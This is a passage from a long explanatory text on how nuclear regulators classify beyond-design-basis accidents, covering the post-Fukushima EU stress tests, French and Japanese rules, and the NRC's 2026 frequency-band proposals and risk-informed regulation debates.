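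An event's official classification can nevertheless depend on the plant's history. Under the IAEA guide, a blackout at an existing plant counts as a design extension condition only if the original design included equipment to deal with it. Otherwise it is beyond the design basis. The same blackout could therefore be classified differently at two plants, with the less demanding category applied to the older one because it had less protection. To counter this, the guide calls for owners of older plants to look for reasonable improvements in periodic safety reviews. WENRA also requires regular reviews of the chosen design extension conditions, which Japan did not have when the tsunami estimates for Fukushima changed.

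### The stress tests of 2011–12

In March 2011, European Union leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the EU to reassess how far conditions could exceed a plant's design basis before the plant failed. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Plant owners carried out the tests, national regulators reviewed them, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' reports.

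For earthquakes and floods, owners started from the design value and increased the assumed hazard until the plant lost an essential function. For example, a hypothetical plant designed for a 5-meter flood might lose its outside power at 5.3 meters, its diesel generators at 5.8, and its last means of cooling at 6.4. The owner would report each of these heights and describe changes that could raise them, such as moving an electrical panel, which might gain half a meter.

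In the second part, owners assumed that the plant had lost outside power, then its emergency generators, then its remaining backup supplies. They did not have to identify a hazard that would cause these losses or consider how likely they were. They also assumed the loss of the ultimate heat sink on the same basis. At each step they reported how long the crew would have before fuel damage became unavoidable. They had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours and that light portable equipment would arrive only after 24 hours.

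The results, which the European Commission published in October 2012, gave no technical reason to close any plant. But at four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or the heat sink. Only four countries had backup safety systems fully independent of the normal ones and well protected against external events. The Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion.

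The test results were not binding, and national regulators still decided whether to require these improvements. Owners examined their own plants, and reviewers had only a few months to check the work.

### France's hardened safety core and rapid response force

France went further than most countries. In June 2012 its nuclear safety authority ordered the state-controlled utility EDF to create a "hardened safety core" at each plant, a limited set of equipment and procedures meant to survive events well beyond the plant's original design basis. It must prevent a meltdown or slow its progress, limit large releases, and let the crew keep managing the emergency.

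EDF's hardened safety core includes an additional diesel generator for each reactor, another source of water and a protected emergency center. New parts must withstand shaking at least 50% stronger than the plant was originally designed for, and at least as strong as that expected at the site once in 20,000 years. EDF did not have to rebuild the whole plant to this standard, which would have been far more expensive and perhaps impossible.

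The authority also ordered EDF to set up a rapid response force. About 300 people work from four regional bases, with their own pumps, generators and vehicles. They must begin work at a damaged plant within 12 hours of mobilization and be able to relieve its staff within 24. Unlike the two US centers for FLEX, which mainly supply machinery, the French force also brings trained crews, who can help if the people on shift are exhausted, injured or unable to leave the control room.

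Permanent equipment took longer to provide. The deadline for the additional diesels slipped from the end of 2018 to the end of 2020, and EDF has deferred other parts of the core to later safety reviews. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has recommended that the core be in place before the lifetime extension of France's 1,300-megawatt reactors begins. Until it is, those plants depend more heavily on the response force and other interim measures.

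### Japan's 2013 standards and Tsuruga 2

Japan made protection against severe accidents a legal requirement. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's new standards took effect in July 2013, and a change in the law applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. Owners had to pass a review against the standards before restarting their reactors. They could not avoid a requirement by showing that it cost more than it was worth, as a US owner sometimes can under the backfit rule.

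The standards require permanent and mobile sources of backup power. Batteries must be able to supply essential equipment for 24 hours, with operators disconnecting less important loads after the first eight. Owners also had to build a separate, protected facility from which staff could cool the reactor and control the containment after a terrorist attack, such as a deliberate aircraft crash. They had five years to finish it after the regulator approved the detailed construction plans for the main plant. In March 2020, Kyushu Electric had to shut down Sendai 1, which was otherwise licensed to run, because the company had missed this deadline.

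Tsuruga 2, a reactor on the Sea of Japan coast that began operating in 1987, has faced the most severe consequence so far. The standards do not allow a plant's most important buildings to stand on a fault that could move. A fault counts as active if the plant's owner cannot rule out that it moved in roughly the last 120,000 to 130,000 years. Japan Atomic Power applied to restart the reactor in 2015. The review stopped more than once, partly because the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its data.

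The dispute was about a fault roughly 300 meters north of the reactor building. Japan Atomic Power argued that the fault was inactive and did not continue beneath the reactor. The regulator concluded that the company had not shown either claim to be true, and in November 2024 it formally rejected the application, the first refusal under the 2013 standards. The reactor cannot run unless a new application succeeds, and the company has said it intends to submit one.

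The regulator did not have to prove that the fault was active, so uncertainty counted against the owner. At Fukushima, by contrast, TEPCO had continued to operate while experts studied an uncertain tsunami estimate. Adding pumps or generators would not have made the application acceptable, because the rule concerns the ground under the building. The drawback of such a rule is that it may close a plant that would never have had an accident, and in this case the decision took nine years.

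### Permanent and portable equipment compared

A portable generator costs much less than a permanent backup, which needs a building, cables, pipes and regular tests, and may have to withstand a stronger earthquake than the rest of the plant. For new plants, the IAEA guide generally calls for permanent equipment to deal with design extension conditions and reserves portable equipment for the later stages of an accident or very rare external events. But it says portable equipment may be the only reasonable improvement at some existing plants.

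The NRC's analysis of the storm at Duane Arnold supports this preference for permanent equipment in the first hours, because the most important accident sequence in the analysis left no time to connect a portable pump. A separate diesel that operators could start from the control room might have prevented core damage in some of these cases. Staff would still have been needed, but they would have had fewer and simpler tasks.

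The European levels are also stricter on two points where the NRC's commissioners chose the weaker option. At least one means of removing heat must work after an external hazard more severe than the design basis, whereas the 2019 US rule covers hazards only up to the original design basis. If a European plant relies on venting to control containment pressure, the vent must have adequate filtration. The NRC decided not to require filters.

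In the United States, the Fukushima task force wanted a similar category, and a group led by NRC commissioner George Apostolakis recommended a "design-enhancement category" for accidents beyond the design basis, as Nourbakhsh recounts. American and European rules differ less in practice than their terminology suggests, since WENRA lets existing plants count mobile equipment if it has permanent, accessible connection points and owners maintain and test it. France and Japan require both permanent and mobile equipment. A permanent diesel generator is available sooner, but one stored elsewhere may survive an explosion or flood that destroys everything installed at the plant.

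### Whether the category is only a longer list

Critics can fairly object that regulators have only added a second list of chosen accidents, the design extension conditions, to the list of design-basis accidents. An accident that nobody thought of will be missing from both. The extended design basis also still has limits. The French hardened core, for example, has its own design earthquake, and a stronger one could still make it fail.

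Supporters reply that a margin assessment, like FLEX planning, does not require anyone to name the cause of an accident. If a plant would lose its last source of cooling water after six hours without power, the owner can provide another source without determining what might cut the power.

Fukushima Daiichi shows both the weakness and the strength of this reply. In 2009 TEPCO's tsunami estimate was 6.1 meters, and the main buildings stood at about 10 meters. A stress test of the flood defenses would have shown a margin of almost 4 meters, more than 60% of the estimate. That might have reassured everyone, but the margin was only as reliable as the estimate. The other half of the test, which assumes the loss of one power supply after another, would have been much harder to dismiss. It would have shown that the crew had batteries for about eight hours and no procedure for losing AC and DC power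 together.

Regulators still have to decide which losses to assume. A test that assumes the generators fail but the batteries keep working would have missed part of what happened at Units 1, 2 and 4. But the possible losses are easier to cover than their possible causes, which have no obvious end. A plant has only a few essential functions, such as electricity, cooling water and the ability to lower the reactor pressure, and engineers can work through the loss of each one.

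## Sorting events by estimated frequency

Regulators must decide how strictly a plant's owner has to prove that the plant would survive a loss of power or cooling. US regulators have mostly done this with a fixed list of events. The alternative is to estimate how often each event would happen and base the design requirements for it on that estimate.

### Farmer's curve

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, who led reactor safety work at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed sorting accidents by estimated frequency instead of dividing them into credible and incredible ones. He saw no logical boundary between the two groups. An accident that regulators called incredible might be just a series of ordinary failures, such as a worn valve followed by a faulty gauge, while some accidents they treated as credible were extremely unlikely.

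Farmer replaced the boundary with a curve on a graph. One axis showed how much radioactive iodine an accident would release, and the other showed how often the accident would happen. Designers would plot every accident they could identify and change the plant if a point lay above the curve. Over most of its length, the curve followed the rule

f = f₀ × (C₀ / C)^1.5

where C is the size of the release, f is the highest tolerable frequency for a release of that size, and f₀ is the frequency tolerated for a reference release C₀. Suppose, to take an invented starting point, that the curve tolerates a release of 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) once in 1,000 reactor-years. It would then tolerate 10,000 curies once in about 32,000 reactor-years and 100,000 curies once in a million. If the exponent were 1, the average release per year would be the same at every point on the curve. With an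 exponent of 1.5, the average falls by about two-thirds each time the release grows tenfold, so the curve is stricter on large accidents.

Farmer's scheme covers every accident, however rare, and an accident is tolerable only if it is rare enough for its size. But designers need to know each accident's frequency, and in the 1960s nobody could supply those figures, as the AEC's attempt to update WASH-740 had shown. Testing accidents against a curve one at a time is also flawed, because a plant with a hundred possible accidents just below the line passes as easily as a plant with one.

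### The Licensing Modernization Project

Probabilistic risk assessment later gave designers a way to make the estimates. American designers of reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt had a strong reason to use it, because the NRC's standard list describes accidents in water-cooled plants. Southern Company, an electric utility, led the Licensing Modernization Project to develop a method for these reactors, and the US Department of Energy shared the cost, according to Southern Company's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors*. The Nuclear Energy Institute set out the method in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019). The NRC accepted it as one way to select events for such reactors in *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based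 Methodology* (2020).

The designer begins with a PRA, which traces what could follow each initiating event (the failure or disturbance that starts the trouble). Analysts group similar sequences into families and estimate how often each family would occur per plant-year, counting all the reactors at the plant together. They then sort the families by their mean frequency:

- Anticipated operational occurrences happen more than once in 100 plant-years.
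- Design-basis events happen between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years.
- Beyond-design-basis events happen between once in 10,000 and once in two million plant-years.

One initiating event can produce sequences in all three bands. In an example with invented numbers, a reactor's main cooling stops once in 20 plant-years. An ordinary backup pump usually takes over, and this sequence is an anticipated occurrence. The pump fails once in 50 attempts, leaving only a passive system that removes heat without electricity. The plant therefore relies on the passive system once in 1,000 plant-years, which makes this sequence a design-basis event. If the passive system fails once in 500 such cases, all three failures occur together once in 500,000 plant-years, and that sequence is beyond the design basis.

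The analysts also calculate the radiation dose that each family would give a person at the edge of the exclusion area over 30 days, and compare it with a frequency-consequence target derived from Farmer's curve. The target dose is 1 rem for an event that happens once in 100 plant-years, 25 rem for once in 10,000, and 750 rem, which would probably be fatal, for once in two million. Multiplying each dose by its frequency gives 0.01, 0.0025 and about 0.0004 rem a year, so this target is also stricter on large accidents. Between these points the exponent is about 1.4 for design-basis events and 1.6 for rarer ones, close to Farmer's 1.5, although he measured iodine rather than dose.

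The target is a reference for judging margins, and exceeding it does not automatically disqualify a design. Separate limits apply to the total risk from all events, because a plant could have many possible accidents that each fall just below the target but add up to an unacceptable risk.

This method defines design-basis accidents last. The designer first works out which safety functions keep the design-basis events within the target. The designer then chooses equipment that can perform those functions in every design-basis event and classifies it as safety-related. Analysts repeat the calculation for each event using pessimistic assumptions, with only the safety-related equipment working. The dose must stay within the siting limit of 25 rem.

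A design-basis accident can be much less likely than the event it came from. Suppose a leak happens once in 1,000 plant-years and ordinary ventilation filters keep the dose to 0.2 rem. In the corresponding design-basis accident, the filters fail and the dose rises to 8 rem, which is acceptable. If the filters fail in only one of 5,000 leaks, a leak with failed filters happens once in five million plant-years. That is too rare for any of the three bands, but the designer must still analyze it. The method therefore uses frequency to find accidents but keeps much of the older pessimism when analyzing them.

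### Part 53 and the blank sheet of paper

The NRC's Part 53 licensing rules, in force since April 29, 2026, require every applicant to identify and analyze "licensing-basis events". *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide the agency issued in March, summarizes the requirement. Together, the events must cover equipment failures, human errors, and hazards inside and outside the plant, in combinations chosen with the help of risk estimates. They must range from anticipated occurrences to "very unlikely event sequences".

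At least one licensing-basis event must be a design-basis accident. Part 53 has one set of safety criteria for design-basis accidents and another for all other licensing-basis events. The applicant uses the analysis to confirm that the plant's design and operating programs meet both sets, and to determine what the equipment and staff must be able to do. In August 2026 the NRC also asked for comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide to measuring a plant's overall risk and setting objectives for it.

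The March guide tells designers to look for events without relying on predefined lists, "starting with a blank sheet of paper". They identify initiating events and trace the sequences that could follow before deciding which ones belong in the application. The guide also covers applications under the older licensing rules in Parts 50 and 52. Under those rules, applicants for water-cooled reactors must still account for departures from the NRC's review manual, so the old list still serves as a check.

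Searching for hazards without starting from a list can find ones that no list contains. Engineers who examined how each component of the Fermi plant could fail might have foreseen that loose zirconium could block the coolant, but not if they had worked from the incomplete construction drawings. This approach removes the bias toward past accidents, but its results depend on how well the team knows the design.

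### The definitions proposed in July 2026

The list remains central under Parts 50 and 52. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds", where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on credible and realistic risks. In response, the NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would define both "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in section 50.2. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* lists these definitions as one of the proposal's 17 main provisions.

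Section 50.49, which covers electrical equipment, already defines "design basis event", but that definition does not expressly apply to the rule that identifies safety-related equipment. The proposal would make the two consistent. Mike Franovich, a senior NRC executive, told the agency's advisory committee that staff and applicants had spent a lot of time debating whether new designs needed exemptions from rules that did not fit them, according to the NRC transcript *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026).

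NRC staff put the numerical thresholds in a draft guide, DG-1454, rather than in the proposed regulation so that applicants could justify a different approach without seeking an exemption. The agency could also change the numbers later without rewriting the rule.

The new definitions would be mandatory for applications under Parts 50 and 52 filed at least 180 days after a final rule takes effect. Existing licensees and applicants could adopt them voluntarily. The staff did not change the definition of "design bases" because the staff already use frequencies to choose design values for tornadoes, hurricanes and earthquakes.

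Franovich said in July that the NRC hoped to finish the rule later in 2026. On October 22 the agency completed a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). By early December the NRC had not announced a final version of the July proposal.

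### Three bands and the analysis each requires

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the thresholds in a letter of July 24, ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). DG-1454 sorts initiating events by the upper 95% confidence bound on their frequency, a value that analysts are 95% confident the true frequency does not exceed:

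| Class in DG-1454 | Upper bound per reactor-year | Analysis required |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 or more | Traditional pessimistic methods, to show that safety-related equipment can cope |
| Beyond-design-basis event | Below 1 in 10,000, down to 1 in 1 million | Realistic methods, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties |
| Non-credible event | Below 1 in 1 million | None, unless another regulation requires it |

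Design-basis events include both anticipated occurrences and postulated accidents. For events beyond the design basis, analysts may also count on ordinary equipment that the initiating event would not disable. They must still show that defense in depth is adequate, justify the safety margins and check for cliff-edge effects. Station blackout and failure of the control rods to enter the core belong in this middle category because existing regulations require applicants to consider them. The staff first considered classifying them as design-basis events. DG-1454 includes qualitative criteria for deciding that an event is not credible.

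Some events would still have to be analyzed even if their estimated frequency were low. Modern estimates put the frequency of a complete rupture of the largest cooling pipe well below once in 10,000 reactor-years. But the emergency cooling rule, section 50.46, separately requires calculations for breaks up to that size, and the new bands alone would not remove that requirement. The proposal also keeps the siting dose calculation, and applicants could not skip it by arguing that a meltdown is too rare.

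DG-1454 sorts initiating events by frequency, while the Licensing Modernization Project sorts whole sequences, and this makes a large practical difference. In the earlier invented example, the main cooling stops once in 20 years, so its loss is a design-basis event in DG-1454 whatever happens afterwards. The designer would use a pessimistic calculation to show that the safety-related passive system can handle the loss. The sequence in which the passive system also fails, once in 500,000 plant-years, has no band of its own in DG-1454, although it is frequent enough to count as a beyond-design-basis event in the project's method.

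The NRC explains that applicants would typically need a full risk assessment to estimate sequence frequencies, and it did not want to add a burden that Part 50 does not already impose. Initiating events are easier to count, and operating records exist for many of them. However, the bands do not directly show how often the plant's defenses would fail together.

### An event with a mean in one band and an upper bound in another

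Analysts are usually unsure of a rare event's frequency, so they describe it with a range of possible values. They often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If the median for an event is 1.5 in 100,000 per reactor-year and the 95th percentile is ten times higher, the mean is about 4 in 100,000, because the high values pull it above the median.

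DG-1454 classifies an event by the upper bound of its estimated frequency, so an event whose upper bound falls in the design-basis range is a design-basis event even if its mean falls below that range. The designer would therefore have to use pessimistic methods and show that safety-related equipment can handle the event.

If new experiments then narrowed the range so that the upper bound was only three times the middle estimate, but left the mean at 4 in 100,000, the upper bound would fall to about 9.6 in 100,000. The event would move into the middle band and qualify for realistic analysis. This gives designers a useful incentive to reduce their uncertainty, but also a reason to report a range that is too narrow, so reviewers need to check the range as carefully as the estimate.

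The extra caution has a limit. For a lognormal distribution,

upper 95% bound ÷ mean = e^(1.645σ − σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread of the logarithm. In the first case above, σ is 1.4 and the ratio is about 3.8. The ratio cannot exceed about 3.9, which it reaches when σ is 1.645. An event with a mean of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year would therefore always have an upper bound below 1 in a million, however uncertain the analysts were. Using the upper bound can correct for an acknowledged uncertainty of a few times, but it is no remedy for a missing cause that makes the estimate 16 times too low, as in the earlier tsunami example.

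Analysts cannot confirm the lowest estimated frequencies from operating records alone, so they combine failure data with models and judgment. People disagree about how far to trust the results.

### Fifty events that are each too rare to count

Suppose that a designer identifies 50 separate initiating events and that each has a frequency of 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. Each one is below the threshold of 1 in a million, so the designer may treat all 50 as non-credible. Yet the chance that at least one of them happens is almost exactly

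50 × 0.0000005 = 0.000025 per reactor-year

The 50 events have a combined frequency of 2.5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or once in 40,000 reactor-years. That is 25 times the threshold for a single event and well inside the band that requires analysis. If the plant had no defense against any of them, they would damage the core at half the rate that WASH-1400 gave as its central estimate for all causes combined.

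The expected total is lower if 5 in 10 million is each event's upper bound. With the same spread as in the first case above, each mean would be about 1.3 in 10 million, and the expected total would be about once in 150,000 reactor-years, still nearly seven times the threshold.

Whether designers have to analyze events can therefore depend on how they group them. If the 50 events are breaks at 50 welds along one pipe, a designer can treat the same danger as 50 non-credible events by counting each weld separately, or as one beyond-design-basis event with a frequency of 2.5 in 100,000 by counting "a break in this pipe."

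Groups can also be too broad. Suppose that a pipe has a small leak once in 500 reactor-years and a complete rupture once in 500,000. If the designer puts both in one group, the small leaks make the whole group a design-basis event, and the rupture, as its worst member, requires pessimistic analysis. If the designer separates them, the rupture qualifies for realistic analysis. Separating them is reasonable because they place very different demands on the plant. It would not be reasonable to treat breaks at 50 welds in one pipe as separate events if they would all have the same effect.

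A sensible rule would group events by how the plant has to respond, then add up the frequencies in each group and analyze its most demanding event. The NRC intends DG-1454 to describe acceptable ways of identifying, grouping and quantifying initiating events, so that each goes into the appropriate class.

Grouping rules don't solve the problem when the 50 events are truly different. One might involve a crane, another a chemical leak, and a third an unusual electrical fault, each requiring a different response. In that case, only a limit on the total can show how much risk the designer has set aside. The Licensing Modernization Project has such limits, and the IAEA requires designers to add up the accidents they claim to have practically eliminated. A Part 50 applicant who sorts initiating events without a full risk assessment may never calculate the total.

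An event's category also depends on how the designer defines the initiating event. Suppose a plant loses its normal water supply once in ten reactor-years and an ordinary backup fails once in 2,000 attempts. Loss of the normal supply is a design-basis event. But if the designer defines the initiating event as the loss of both supplies, its frequency is 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, which would put it in the middle band if the uncertainty were small. The designer could then use more lenient methods to analyze a plant with neither supply. DG-1454 limits when designers may include an independent failure of a non-safety system in an initiating event. The ACRS asked the staff to explain the intent of those limits more clearly.

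### The committee's comments

The advisory committee supported the proposal overall and called the use of thresholds "viable". It also warned that making such broad changes so quickly could leave contradictions, and urged the staff to look for them during the comment period. Three of its comments on DG-1454 concern larger issues than the wording about initiating events.

The committee suggested adding criteria for consequences within each frequency band, as the Licensing Modernization Project does. In DG-1454, two events that each happen once in 200,000 reactor-years fall in the same band, even if one would expose a person at the site boundary to 0.5 rem and the other to 500. The project's target at that frequency is about 170 rem, based on a straight line between its fixed points on a logarithmic graph, so only the second event would exceed it. DG-1454 requires adequate margins and defense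 in depth for both events, but these are matters of judgment. A dose criterion would give applicants and reviewers a common starting point.

The committee also objected to conflicting definitions. An engineer who moves between the two methods will find the same words used differently:

| | Licensing Modernization Project | DG-1454 |
|---|---|---|
| What analysts sort | Families of event sequences | Initiating events |
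| Estimate that decides the class | Mean | Upper 95% bound |
| Anticipated occurrences | A separate class | Part of the design-basis events |
| Design-basis events | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 or more per reactor-year |
| Lower limit for beyond-design-basis events | 1 in 2 million per plant-year | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |

Part 50 would still not define "design-basis accident," so a reader could not tell whether it means the same thing as "design basis event," which the rules also use. The confusion could affect designs, because a PRA result copied from one method into the other might put an event in the wrong class and lead the designer to buy the wrong grade of equipment. The ACRS suggested that the staff consider additional guidance, which could translate between the methods but would not remove the conflict without a common definition.

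In its most important comment, the committee questioned DG-1454's claim that a plant that complies with Part 50 or 52 inherently has enough defense in depth. The committee agreed that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors for which the AEC and NRC wrote those rules, but doubted that it is true of new designs with unfamiliar coolants, passive safety systems, and more closely integrated control and protection systems.

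The rules on blackout and failed control rods came from decades of experience with water-cooled plants. They cover two combinations of failures that an analysis of single initiating events would miss. A reactor cooled by molten salt may have equally dangerous combinations that no rule covers, because too few have operated to reveal them. In the invented example of the failed passive system, the initiating event is too common to be beyond the design basis, and the design-basis analysis does not assume that the whole safety system fails. Many designers also carry out a risk assessment, but without one, the combination of that event and total system failure could go unexamined.

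In its comments on a separate siting guide, the ACRS noted that in some very small reactors, a surge in the chain reaction without a shutdown could do significantly more harm than a loss of cooling, which departs from the usual ranking of hazards. Designers who use the Licensing Modernization Project must assess defense in depth separately, even when they apply under Part 50. The committee concluded that other advanced designs appear to need the same assessment, and asked the staff to specify when compliance with the older rules is enough. The assessment would add some of the work that the NRC hoped to avoid by using initiating events, but it is a reasonable condition for applying old rules to reactors they were not written for.

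The committee did not request a reply to its letter. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's future reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The agency says this will help it meet the deadlines in the executive order while preserving independent review (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Gregory Halnon, the committee's chairman, endorsed the change.

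## The dispute over risk-informed and performance-based regulation

The frequency bands in DG-1454 are part of a broader move toward what the NRC calls "risk-informed, performance-based" regulation. The agency has pursued this change for decades and now proposes to speed it up. The phrase joins two ideas, one about how regulators choose a requirement and the other about how they word it, and a person can favor one and oppose the other.

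### Two distinctions and four kinds of rule

Under a deterministic requirement, regulators choose an accident or loss that a plant must withstand, and nobody has to calculate its likelihood. A risk-informed requirement also considers estimated likelihood and consequences. The NRC chose the word "informed" deliberately. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agency bases its decisions on traditional engineering analysis as well as PRA results.

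A prescriptive requirement specifies the equipment or method. A performance-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the means to the owner. US rules already include all four combinations:

| | Prescriptive | Performance-based |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Appendix K: analysts must multiply decay heat by 1.2 | Section 50.155 (FLEX): owners must be able to keep the core cool without the plant's installed alternating current, whatever the cause and by means they choose |
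| Risk-informed | The 1984 rule on failed control rods: owners must install listed equipment, because common-cause failures looked too likely | The 1988 blackout rule: the hours required depend on how often power fails and how reliable the diesels are, and owners choose how to cope |

Rules can be risk-informed or performance-based to varying degrees, but distinguishing the two helps to separate the arguments. The 1984 rule relied on estimates of likelihood but left owners little choice. FLEX gives owners a great deal of freedom without relying on any such estimate.

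A performance-based rule works best when an inspector can observe the result, such as a crew connecting a pump within an hour. The most disputed rules require a calculated frequency, such as a core damage frequency of one in a million reactor-years, which no inspector can observe.

### The case for change

In early 2011, shortly before the Fukushima accident, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko asked commissioner George Apostolakis to lead a study of how the agency should regulate in 10 to 15 years' time. The study produced *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (Apostolakis, Lui and colleagues, 2012), known as NUREG-2150. The group judged design-basis accidents a sound approach to licensing, but the list of these accidents was more than 30 years old, and regulators had not revised it to reflect operating experience or risk studies.

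As one example, the group cites the sprays that start automatically in some containments to lower the pressure after a pipe break. At many plants, the sprays draw water from the same tank as the emergency cooling pumps. In an accident that is more likely than the pipe break but does not threaten the containment, the sprays can therefore use up water that the core needs.

The group also found that the NRC treated natural hazards inconsistently. A plant's design-basis earthquake might be much rarer than its design-basis flood, so the plant could be better protected against earthquakes than against floods without anyone intending it.

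Risk assessment has revealed dangers that engineers had neglected. In 1990 a French study found that under some conditions, core damage could be about as likely during shutdown or low-power operation as at full power. Decay heat is lower during a shutdown, but workers may have opened the reactor and taken safety equipment out of service. The NRC then sponsored similar studies of two US plants, and analysts in many countries now include shutdowns in their risk assessments.

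Supporters of change also object to spending heavily on equipment that contributes little to safety. Safety-related equipment must meet special standards for quality and testing, even if a PRA shows that its failure would hardly matter. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2003) proposed letting owners sort equipment by its importance to safety and adjust these standards accordingly.

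Designers of reactors that do not use water object that they must comply with rules written for water-cooled plants or request exemptions, even though those rules may make little sense for their designs. The ACRS noted in its July 2026 letter that many regulations contain fixed limits and that applicants can propose an alternative only by requesting an exemption. Exemptions take time to prepare and review, and the next applicant with a similar design may have to make the same argument.

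If the old rules were removed, the NRC would still have to find reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes how the agency might do so without the "existing amalgam" of requirements that had supported decades of safe operation. For years the NRC had used measures of a plant's total risk as one factor in its decisions. Part 53, as proposed at the time, would have made such a measure a licensing requirement.

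### The category proposed in 2012

Apostolakis and colleagues wanted to keep design-basis accidents and add a "design-enhancement category" for events such as station blackout. The new category would fall between design-basis accidents and the residual risk. It resembled the extended design basis that the Fukushima task force had recommended in 2011, but the two groups treated cost differently.

The task force wanted its measures to count as adequate protection, which the NRC must ensure regardless of cost. Apostolakis and colleagues would have considered cost when setting requirements in their category. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1987 that the NRC could do this for safety requirements that go beyond adequate protection.

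Each owner would also have kept a risk assessment of its plant, eventually covering all hazards and operating conditions, and updated it periodically. The assessment might have revealed a weakness that the owner had to fix, or shown that a design-basis event deserved less strict treatment and could move into the new category. For existing reactors, the group thought keeping the rules stable was more valuable for the time being than revising the list of design-basis accidents.

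In December 2015 Victor McCree, the NRC's senior staff official, advised the commissioners against the plan. He argued in *Recommendations on Issues Related to Implementation of a Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (McCree, 2015) that the existing framework was effective and well understood, and that improvements after Fukushima were going ahead under it. Bringing every plant's PRA up to the necessary standard would be expensive, and the staff agreed with commenters that the benefits would probably not justify the cost for plants already running. The staff expected internal guidance for rule writers to provide most of the benefits of a new category and to take less than half a person-year of work.

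The staff had also considered a voluntary version, which would have let an owner with a suitable PRA change how the plant dealt with some accidents without seeking an exemption. The owner would also have had to address any significant risks identified in the PRA. This version also attracted little support. In July 2015, industry representatives told the NRC that owners probably would not use a separate draft rule relaxing requirements for the largest and least likely pipe breaks, because it would cost too much to implement.

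NRC staff decided not to develop criteria for how much defense in depth is enough, estimating that the work would take 6.3 person-years for power reactors alone. In a formal dissent, one staff member estimated 1 to 1.5 person-years for the whole agency. The NRC's lawyers thought the staff's paper might overstate the difficulty, and advised that criteria would make decisions more consistent and easier to defend in court. The safeguards committee agreed that the new category was unnecessary at that time, but wanted the staff to work with owners on the voluntary version.

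The commissioners kept the existing framework in a decision that the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers* dates to March 9, 2016. The missing criteria matter more now because the July 2026 proposal makes several new freedoms conditional on adequate defense in depth.

### What risk assessments leave out

A PRA includes only the accident sequences that its analysts thought of and chose to model. Siu and colleagues accept that no practical method can guarantee a complete set, and that modeling thousands of sequences, as modern assessments do, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, and studies of shutdown became common only after the French work of 1990. Earlier estimates left out these contributions, and readers could not have detected the omission from the totals.

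As supporters of PRA can point out, a fixed list cannot include an unimagined accident either, and a systematic search will usually find more accidents than a list inherited from the 1960s. But the older method's pessimistic assumptions also leave spare capacity, and Apostolakis and colleagues say one purpose of those assumptions is to protect against such "unknown unknowns". PRA analysts aim to be realistic and do not deliberately add pessimism to cover uncertainty. If regulators use a realistic calculation to justify removing equipment, they may also remove protection that the calculation did not count.

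The quality of the data varies greatly. The NRC has compared the failure rates used in PRAs with component records and found them generally consistent. Estimates for whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with experience for four of the five types of system it compared. Early analysts who relied on expert judgment overestimated how often accidents would begin. PRA therefore has good support where failures are common enough to count. The evidence is much weaker for extreme floods and earthquakes. Apostolakis and colleagues found that the analysis of these events has serious limitations at very low frequencies and that few people are qualified to do it.

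Common causes of failure are another weakness. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, uses Fukushima's 13 emergency generators as an example. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be

13 × (1/10)^12 × 9/10 ≈ 1 in 85 billion

One tsunami left the plant with a single working generator. A competent analyst today would not assume, as the example does, that generators fail independently. But General Electric used similar reasoning in 1966, when it multiplied the failure rates of three major subsystems, each once in 100 years, to conclude that a catastrophic failure had a one-in-a-million chance per year. Modern analysts add terms for common causes, but they must estimate these from few events.

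Human behavior is harder to model than equipment failure. Analysts can study how often a trained operator skips a step in a procedure, but they have much more difficulty estimating how often a crew will misunderstand an accident, as at Three Mile Island, or how often managers will send a warning for further study and take no precautions in the meantime, as at TEPCO. Researchers have developed simulations of the plant and its crew together over time, but Siu and colleagues reported in 2016 that no regulatory decision had yet depended on them.

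A numerical limit also gives an owner something to aim for. Under the July 2026 proposal, a modification that an owner approves based on a PRA would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. A plant that starts at 2 in 100,000 could make twenty modifications that each add 4 in 10 million. Each would pass, but together they would raise the plant's frequency by 40%, and the total would still be well below the limit. An owner whose first calculation gives 6 in 10 million also has much more reason to look for pessimistic assumptions to correct than for optimistic ones.

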